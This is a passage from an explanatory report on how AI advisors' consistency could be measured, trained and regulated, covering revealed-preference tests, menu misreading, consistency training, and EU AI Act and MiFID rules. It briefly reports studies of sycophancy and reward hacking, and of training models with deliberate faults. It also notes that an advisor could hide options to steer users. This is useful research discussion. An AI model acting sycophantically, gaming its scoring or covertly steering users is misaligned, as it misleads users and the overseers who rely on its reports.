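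Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a more ambitious correction, which uses prospect theory to improve medical advice. An analyst would ask a patient about gambles, estimate how much her answers exaggerate losses and certain outcomes, remove these distortions, and apply expected utility theory to what is left. For Nora, this would settle which choice to change. Her liking for a certain million would probably count as a distortion, so the corrected advice might be to wait. But this method treats a preference for certainty as a mistake from the start, so it would remove that preference even if it were a value she would defend.

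The retirement example makes a stronger case for correcting the user. Someone who wants a comfortable old age but always picks the safest investment is likely to end up with much less money. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an advisor that respects her caution about each investment may fail to respect her caution about retirement. The advisor has a reason to correct her attitude to the investments rather than her attitude to retirement, because she chooses the investments for the sake of the retirement. But it can explain this to her in two sentences, so it has little excuse for correcting her silently.

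A system can also help people by limiting their options. A theoretical paper, *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a navigation app that shows Alice two of three possible routes, of which only the best has any value to her. If the app ranked the routes exactly as she would on reflection, it would show her the best two, and she would mistake the second-best for the best 10 percent of the time. If it wrongly ranked the worst route second, it would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly.

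An advisor that disagrees with its user can therefore serve her better than one that shares her preferences. This result depends on the app identifying the best route correctly and on Alice having a true ranking that she sometimes misjudges. A true ranking is plausible for routes, since she can find out which one was faster. It is much less plausible for Nora, who might permanently reject the axiom after thinking about it. Alice also doesn't know that the app has hidden a route better than the worst one, so a developer who wanted to sell her something could use the same method.

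### An advisor that disagrees

An advisor that pointed out conflicts would soon lose its users if they only wanted agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested what people look for in an advisor. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For each dilemma, they inferred from the questionnaire which option a participant's values favoured.

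Participants then read advice from three chatbots and chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. For someone who valued caring for others more than achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party because it would show that she cares, and another because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

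| Advisor | Recommends the favoured option | Reasons from the participant's values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, different decision | No | Yes | 40% |
| Same values, same decision | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Different values, same decision | Yes | No | 29% |

Participants therefore chose the advisor that shared their values but rejected their favoured option more often than they chose either of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to show them alternatives based on what they already care about. An advisor like this might argue to Nora for the hospital by appealing to the love of certainty that makes her want to sell.

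However, a simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and looked only at the recommendation. Two of the three chatbots recommended the favoured option and together received 60 percent of the choices, while the third recommended the alternative. The results would look much the same if participants had paid attention only to the recommendation and had wanted the alternative 40 percent of the time. The two chatbots that recommended the favoured option gave different reasons but were almost equally popular, with no significant difference between them. Park and colleagues had written a fourth set of replies, which recommended the alternative for reasons the participant didn't share. Including it would have shown whether the reasons mattered, but each participant saw only three of the four.

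They acknowledge that the questionnaire may not capture what participants would really have decided. The choices were also hypothetical, and the dilemmas were about competing values, not risk or inconsistent preferences.

The preference for disagreement didn't carry over to new tasks either. When participants considered the same chatbots for jobs such as handling an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would say, they didn't consistently prefer any of them. They rejected all the chatbots in 12 percent of choices about consulting one and 38 percent of choices about letting one act. People may welcome an argument against their own view as long as they still make the decision. An advisor that silently corrects Nora doesn't show her the argument or give her a real chance to reject it.

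## How a consistency requirement could be written and tested

An advisor's consistency can be checked from its answers alone, whereas checking whether it gave Nora the right advice requires first settling what she wants. A regulator or developer could therefore make consistency a requirement with a pass mark. They would need a way to score the answers and a set of questions that a good advisor wouldn't fail.

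### Scoring choices without an answer key

The economist Andrews proposes basing the score on theorems from decision theory. By these theorems, a set of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if all the choices can be explained by some objective, which may be a utility function, a set of probabilities or both. A tester invents choice problems, collects a model's answers and calculates how far they are from satisfying the axioms. If the answers satisfy the axioms, no other test of the same answers can show that they are irrational by that standard. Separate checks for individual kinds of mistake don't guarantee this.

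One of these theorems, by the economist Sydney Afriat, is about shopping. Suppose a model makes two trips, with 10 euros to spend on coffee and tea each time.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | The model buys | Cost of the other trip's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 1 euro | 2 euros | 2 coffees, 4 teas | 8 euros |
| Second trip | 2 euros | 1 euro | 4 coffees, 2 teas | 8 euros |

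On the first trip, the model bought 2 coffees and 4 teas when it could have bought 4 coffees and 2 teas and kept 2 euros, which suggests it prefers 2 coffees and 4 teas. On the second trip, it bought 4 coffees and 2 teas when it could have bought 2 coffees and 4 teas and kept 2 euros, which suggests the reverse preference. If more coffee or tea is always better, no utility function explains both purchases.

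The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such a conflict is. The tester multiplies the budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a purchase as rejected only if it fits the reduced budget. If e is 0.9, the reduced budget is 9 euros, and both rejected purchases cost less than that, so the choices still conflict. If e is 0.8, each rejected purchase costs exactly the reduced budget of 8 euros. The choices then imply only that each purchase is at least as good as the other, which is consistent with indifference. The index is the highest e that leaves no conflict, so here it is 0.8. Andrews's penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.2.

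Andrews recounts that Chen, Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023, before the proposal. They gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, social preferences and food. The average index was above 0.997 in each, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But every task had only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. With two goods, choices can't form a cycle unless two of them already conflict directly, as the coffee and tea purchases do. To find longer cycles like Carla's, a tester needs at least three goods.

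The index can also be a perfect 1 when choices conflict. Suppose the model had bought 3⅓ coffees and 3⅓ teas on the second trip. That purchase would have cost exactly 10 euros on the first trip, so the two choices still contradict each other. But even the slightest reduction in the first trip's budget makes that purchase unaffordable, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the tester draws the prices at random. Even then, a model can easily score 1 by always spending half its budget on each good, whoever it is shopping for.

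Andrews also suggests writing each problem in formal terms first, then describing it in several ways and scoring all the answers together. Contradictory answers to two descriptions of the same problem then lower the score, just as a cycle would. A tester could also add irrelevant numbers to some descriptions to cover all three requirements at once, but a low score wouldn't show which requirement the advisor had broken.

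The tester has to decide whose choices should be consistent with each other. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a forecaster and a shopper should agree. For an advisor, the tester also has to keep the user the same, because good advice to Carla and good advice to someone who cares only about price shouldn't fit a single utility function.

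The choice of axioms also affects which preferences a test penalizes. Andrews describes a stricter test, which requires a model to have one set of probabilities and one utility function for money, and to maximize expected utility. It would penalize a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which Andrews notes some people might want in an AI system. It would also penalize valuing money more in some circumstances than in others, as someone might if she expects illness to raise her bills. Weaker axioms allow both. An advisor that has to meet only the three requirements needs no testing beyond the shopping test.

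### Advisors that misread the menu

The shopping test assumes that the AI system chose from the options the tester gave it. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, drop this assumption. In their model, an AI system first interprets the menu, which may add or remove options, and then picks its favourite from the resulting menu. For example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The system understands "economics literature" more broadly than she does and recommends a paper from a political science journal, and she sees only the recommendation.

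Kops and Tsakas make one assumption about the misreading. If a longer menu includes everything on a shorter one, the system considers every option for the longer menu that it considers for the shorter one. A user can then infer some of its preferences by comparing its recommendations. Suppose Carla shows her advisor only tariff B and it recommends B. She then shows it A and B, and it recommends A. It must have considered B the second time as well, so it prefers A to B. They prove that comparisons like this, and chains of them, reveal everything a user can learn about the system's ranking.

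Recommendations may reveal little about an advisor's preferences, because an advisor can agree with a user on every menu she tries and still have different preferences. Suppose the advisor never recommends tariff C. It recommends A when Carla asks about A and C, B when she asks about B and C, and B even when she asks about C alone. She can't tell whether it ranks C last or would rank C first but never detects that C is available. Kops and Tsakas have a similar example, in which the recommendations show that one option ranks above another but don't show where the third ranks.

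An advisor can also pass a consistency test while misreading almost every menu. In another of their examples, applied here to Ana's treatments, the advisor prefers surgery to radiation and radiation to the drug trial but mixes up the names, reading "surgery" as radiation, "radiation" as the drug trial, and "drug trial" as surgery.

| Ana asks about | The advisor has in mind | It recommends |
|---|---|---|
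| Surgery | Radiation | Radiation, which she didn't ask about |
| Radiation | Drug trial | Drug trial, which she didn't ask about |
| Drug trial | Surgery | Surgery, which she didn't ask about |
| Surgery or radiation | Radiation or drug trial | Radiation |
| Radiation or drug trial | Drug trial or surgery | Surgery, which she didn't ask about |
| Surgery or drug trial | Radiation or surgery | Surgery |
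| All three | All three | Surgery |

Four of the seven recommendations aren't on the menu, but the seven together satisfy the three axioms that Kops and Tsakas use to define a rational AI agent. One of those axioms rules out cycles between pairs, so a tester who looked only for cycles would find nothing wrong.

This advisor does fail a stronger rule from economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under it, an advisor that recommends one option when another is available must never recommend the second when the first is available. This advisor recommends surgery when all three options are available, but radiation when only surgery and radiation are. Kops and Tsakas present the axiom as the exact condition for an advisor to be rational and read menus correctly. But as they write it, an advisor that always recommended surgery, even when surgery wasn't an option, would also satisfy it.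 A tester should therefore check separately that each recommendation is on the menu, and include some menus with a single option, where a misreading is easiest to see.

Trying every menu is practical only for short lists, because three options make seven menus and ten make 1,023. The theory also assumes that an advisor always gives the same answer to the same menu, and Kops and Tsakas leave random answers to future work.

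### Training for consistency

A developer whose advisor fails these tests could train it to be more consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize two answers that are each acceptable but contradict each other. They would add a score for groups of answers and maximize

L + λ × (average of φ).

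Here L is the usual training objective, and φ is 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't. The developer chooses λ, the weight on consistency. Without L, a model could get a perfect score by giving every user the same vague answer.

Pres and colleagues propose this as a general programme but don't test it. They would use language models to judge whether two questions are equivalent and whether two answers agree, so any mistakes in those judgments would become part of the advisor's training. They also warn of "harmful rigidity" in tasks where an answer should depend on context, and say it is an open question how often this happens.

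In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested one version of a consistency requirement on five Google models. They took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They had the model answer each plain question, then trained it to give the same response to the version with the user's opinion. A second method trained the model's internal signals, rather than its words, to match across the two versions.

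Both methods made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The word-matching method did this without lowering accuracy on plain questions, and slightly raised it in the two 27-billion-parameter models. Using old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets generally worked less well than using the model's own answers. Each question had one right answer, and a user's preference for a different answer was no evidence against it.

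The method copies the model's answer to the plain question, including any faults in it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to have particular faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The two methods from Irpan and colleagues reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, by about 50 percentage points. But sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 points with the method that matches internal signals and 10.0 points with the one that matches words, although it fell in about a third of the runs that matched words. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to copy often contained the fault.

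They also found that ordinary instruction tuning protects against this increase in sycophancy. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but the average change was close to zero in the tuned versions. A developer should therefore test an advisor for sycophancy both before and after training it to be consistent.

Another risk is that training removes a difference that matters. In one of Africa and Mani's training examples, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. In the second version, she adds that she is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and the model learns to respond as if she hadn't said so. This made sense in their experiment because the fault they wanted to remove included a tendency to give reckless advice. Ignoring her appetite for risk is probably also right for an emergency fund.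 But an advisor that learned to do the same with pensions would recommend the same portfolio to cautious and bold users, and it would still appear perfectly consistent when tested with the same pairs.

Pres and colleagues argue that models should ignore a user's background only when it is irrelevant to the task. A developer can train for this using some pairs of prompts that should get the same answer and some that should get different answers.

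Translations are a simpler case than opinions, because the language a user writes in seldom affects which option is best for her. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond alike to translated prompts, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Consistency improved significantly across 26 languages. But some translated prompts may need different answers. For example, a question about tenants' rights is probably about Polish law if it is asked in Polish, but not if it is asked in Portuguese.

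### What existing rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This means that a system shouldn't become less accurate or less secure over time, but the rule doesn't require it to give the same answer to two wordings of a question.

Another paragraph comes closer to a consistency requirement by saying that high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise when people use the systems. A regulator could argue that advice that changes with the wording is such an inconsistency. But the article doesn't define "inconsistencies", set a threshold, or mention framing, transitivity or anchors. Developers have to declare how accurate their systems are, and the Commission has to encourage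 benchmarks for accuracy and robustness.

None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the detailed standards. A system that meets these standards will count as complying with the law. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so a standard on robustness could still define "inconsistencies".

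Many advisors will fall outside the article anyway. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the high-risk uses in essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. Advice on investments or electricity tariffs isn't among them. But the law firm William Fry reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a broad-purpose system is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the list. A bank's general advisor that also scored customers' creditworthiness would therefore have to comply in everything it did. An advisor on cancer treatment might fall under the rules for regulated products if the law treats it as a medical device.

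Firms that give investment advice "have to provide suitable personal recommendations to their clients", according to a consultation paper from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2022). They must consider how much risk a client will tolerate and how much she can afford to lose. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management through an automated tool that clients use directly. ESMA (2024) expects firms that use AI to meet the same obligations and act in the client's best interest.

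The suitability duty applies to each recommendation separately. Two funds can both suit the same client, so an advisor could recommend one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without breaching the duty. But if a change of wording led the advisor to recommend an aggressive portfolio instead of a cautious one, at least one of the two would probably be unsuitable. The duty also limits how far a firm can train an advisor for consistency, because an advisor that learned to ignore a client's attitude to risk would violate it.

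Developers also publish specifications of how their own models should behave, and they could add a clause on consistency without any new law. They would then have to test the model's advice, not just ask the model whether it follows the clause. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that models' descriptions of their own traits don't reliably match what they do.

### Terms that every clause needs

A clause for each requirement could specify the test questions, the normal variation between repeated answers, the largest violation it allows and the exceptions. No theorem determines the numbers, so the figures in the drafts that follow are judgments about how much inconsistency users can live with. Some terms would apply to all three clauses:

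- The tester uses the advisor as its users get it, with its usual instructions and reasoning mode, and starts a new conversation for each question.
- The tester scores each wording and order separately, because averaging them first can hide a cycle or create one.
- Answers to exactly the same question may disagree in at most 5 percent of comparisons, unless the advisor says that neither option is better.
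- Each test includes contrast questions, in which a relevant fact changes and the right advice changes with it. The advisor must get 95 percent of these right.
- The tester keeps part of the test set secret, so that developers can't train on it.

Without the limit on repeated answers, an advisor that tossed a coin would pass the clause on wording, because its answers would vary as much when the wording stayed the same as when it changed. An advisor at the 5 percent limit gives its usual answer about 97 percent of the time. If Carla asked it once about each pair among three tariffs, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance that its answers formed a cycle by accident, compared with about 1 in 5 for the advisor that followed its ranking 70 percent of the time.

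The contrast questions catch an advisor that always says "no" or has learned to ignore relevant facts. For Ana's question, the tester could swap the figures for surgery and radiation, and the recommendation should then switch.

### A clause on wording

The tester writes 500 decision problems from the advisor's field. Each problem has two wordings with the same options, outcomes and probabilities, and the advisor answers each wording 20 times. The advisor passes if its answers to different wordings disagree at most 1 percentage point more often than its answers to the same wording. Separate groups of readers each see one wording of a problem, and the tester removes the problem if the groups draw different conclusions about the facts.

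Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the advisor recommends one of them with probability p after one wording and q after the other. The extra disagreement is then (p − q)². The 1-point limit therefore allows a complete reversal in one problem out of 100, or a shift of 10 percentage points in every problem. The three models that Zhang and colleagues tested repeatedly would far exceed this limit without canonicalization.

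The order of the options should count as part of the wording. Otherwise, an advisor that always picked the first option could pass. The clause also needs an exception for cases where the advisor asks the user what she cares about and her answer changes the recommendation.

A test that relies on ordinary readers to judge whether two wordings are equivalent would wrongly mark advisors as inconsistent on some questions about loans. Suppose a user can borrow from her bank or from a rival that charges 12.5 percent a year. One wording gives the bank's rate as 1 percent a month, and the other as 12 percent a year. Most readers would probably take these to be the same, so the problem would stay in the test. But 1 percent a month compounds to 12.68 percent over a year, so the rival is cheaper than the bank in the first wording and more expensive in the second. An advisor that worked this out would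 reverse its recommendation, and the tester would mark it as inconsistent. To avoid this, the tester would need experts in the field as well as ordinary readers to check the pairs, and would have to let developers challenge individual problems.

### A clause on cycles

The tester assembles 200 sets of five options and describes one user's priorities for each set. In half of the sets, the options change in small steps. The advisor compares every pair 20 times in each order. A preference is stable if the advisor makes the same choice at least 17 times out of 20. Stable preferences may form a cycle in at most 1 in 200 groups of three options. The advisor may decline to rank a pair unless its other stable preferences imply a ranking.

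Five options contain ten groups of three, so the 200 sets contain 2,000 groups, or 4,000 when the tester scores each order separately. The clause allows 20 cycles among these 4,000. An advisor that was indifferent between two options would choose a particular one at least 17 times out of 20 about once in 800 attempts, so chance alone should produce only about five cycles even in the worst case. The series of small steps matter because cycles seldom appear among very different options.

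Some correct advice would count as a failure under the clause because it is cyclic. The three lotteries described earlier, with prizes from 1 to 9, tend to beat one another in a cycle. If a user bets her friend that she will draw the higher prize, and the friend lets her choose between two of the lotteries and takes the other, she should choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Each of those choices gives her five chances in nine of winning.

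Playing the first lottery against the second is a different option from playing it against the third, so her preferences aren't really circular. But the test identifies options only by the names of the lotteries. The clause therefore needs an exception for goals that depend on the rejected option, as in bets, contests and negotiations. The exception must apply only when the user has stated such a goal. Otherwise a developer could excuse any cycle by saying the advisor was helping her avoid regret.

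### A clause on anchors

The tester writes 500 questions that ask for a quantity the advisor can't know exactly, such as a price or a duration. The advisor answers each question 20 times when the message includes a high irrelevant number, 20 times when it includes a low one and 20 times when it includes neither. The 95 percent interval for the anchoring index must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Answers given with either number must also differ by no more than 5 percent, on average, from answers given without one, after allowing for variation between repeated runs.

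Doubling the irrelevant number raises the answer by about 7 percent if the index is 0.1, and by about 24 percent if it is 0.31, as with the wheel of fortune. To measure normal variation, the tester can split the 20 answers given without the irrelevant number in half and see how far apart the halves are.

The test needs many questions. With Jhang's 50, the interval for GPT-6.1 Sol extended about 0.12 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to pass. Using 500 questions would narrow that to about 0.04 if the answers varied as much, though they will probably vary more on questions that no model has memorized. All three tests together would take well over 100,000 answers, similar to the number of trials in Buecheler and colleagues' study of sales messages.

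In the contrast questions, the same number comes from an informative source, such as a valuation guide, so the answer should move towards that number. The clause also needs an exception for recommendations, which should take the user's budget into account.

This clause could wrongly count against an advisor in Maria's case. Her advert's reference number looks irrelevant, and the tester may have replaced the real one with a random number. But suppose the website numbers its adverts in sequence, and new ones are now at about 9,000. An advert numbered 3,000 would have been online for a long time, which suggests that buyers have seen the car and thought it wasn't worth the asking price. An advisor that knew this would give a lower valuation after reading 3,000 than after reading 8,900, and the result would look exactly like anchoring. The tester could prevent this by stating in each message that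 the website assigns its numbers at random. But Maria's real messages don't include any such explanation, so the test would be easier than the real task.
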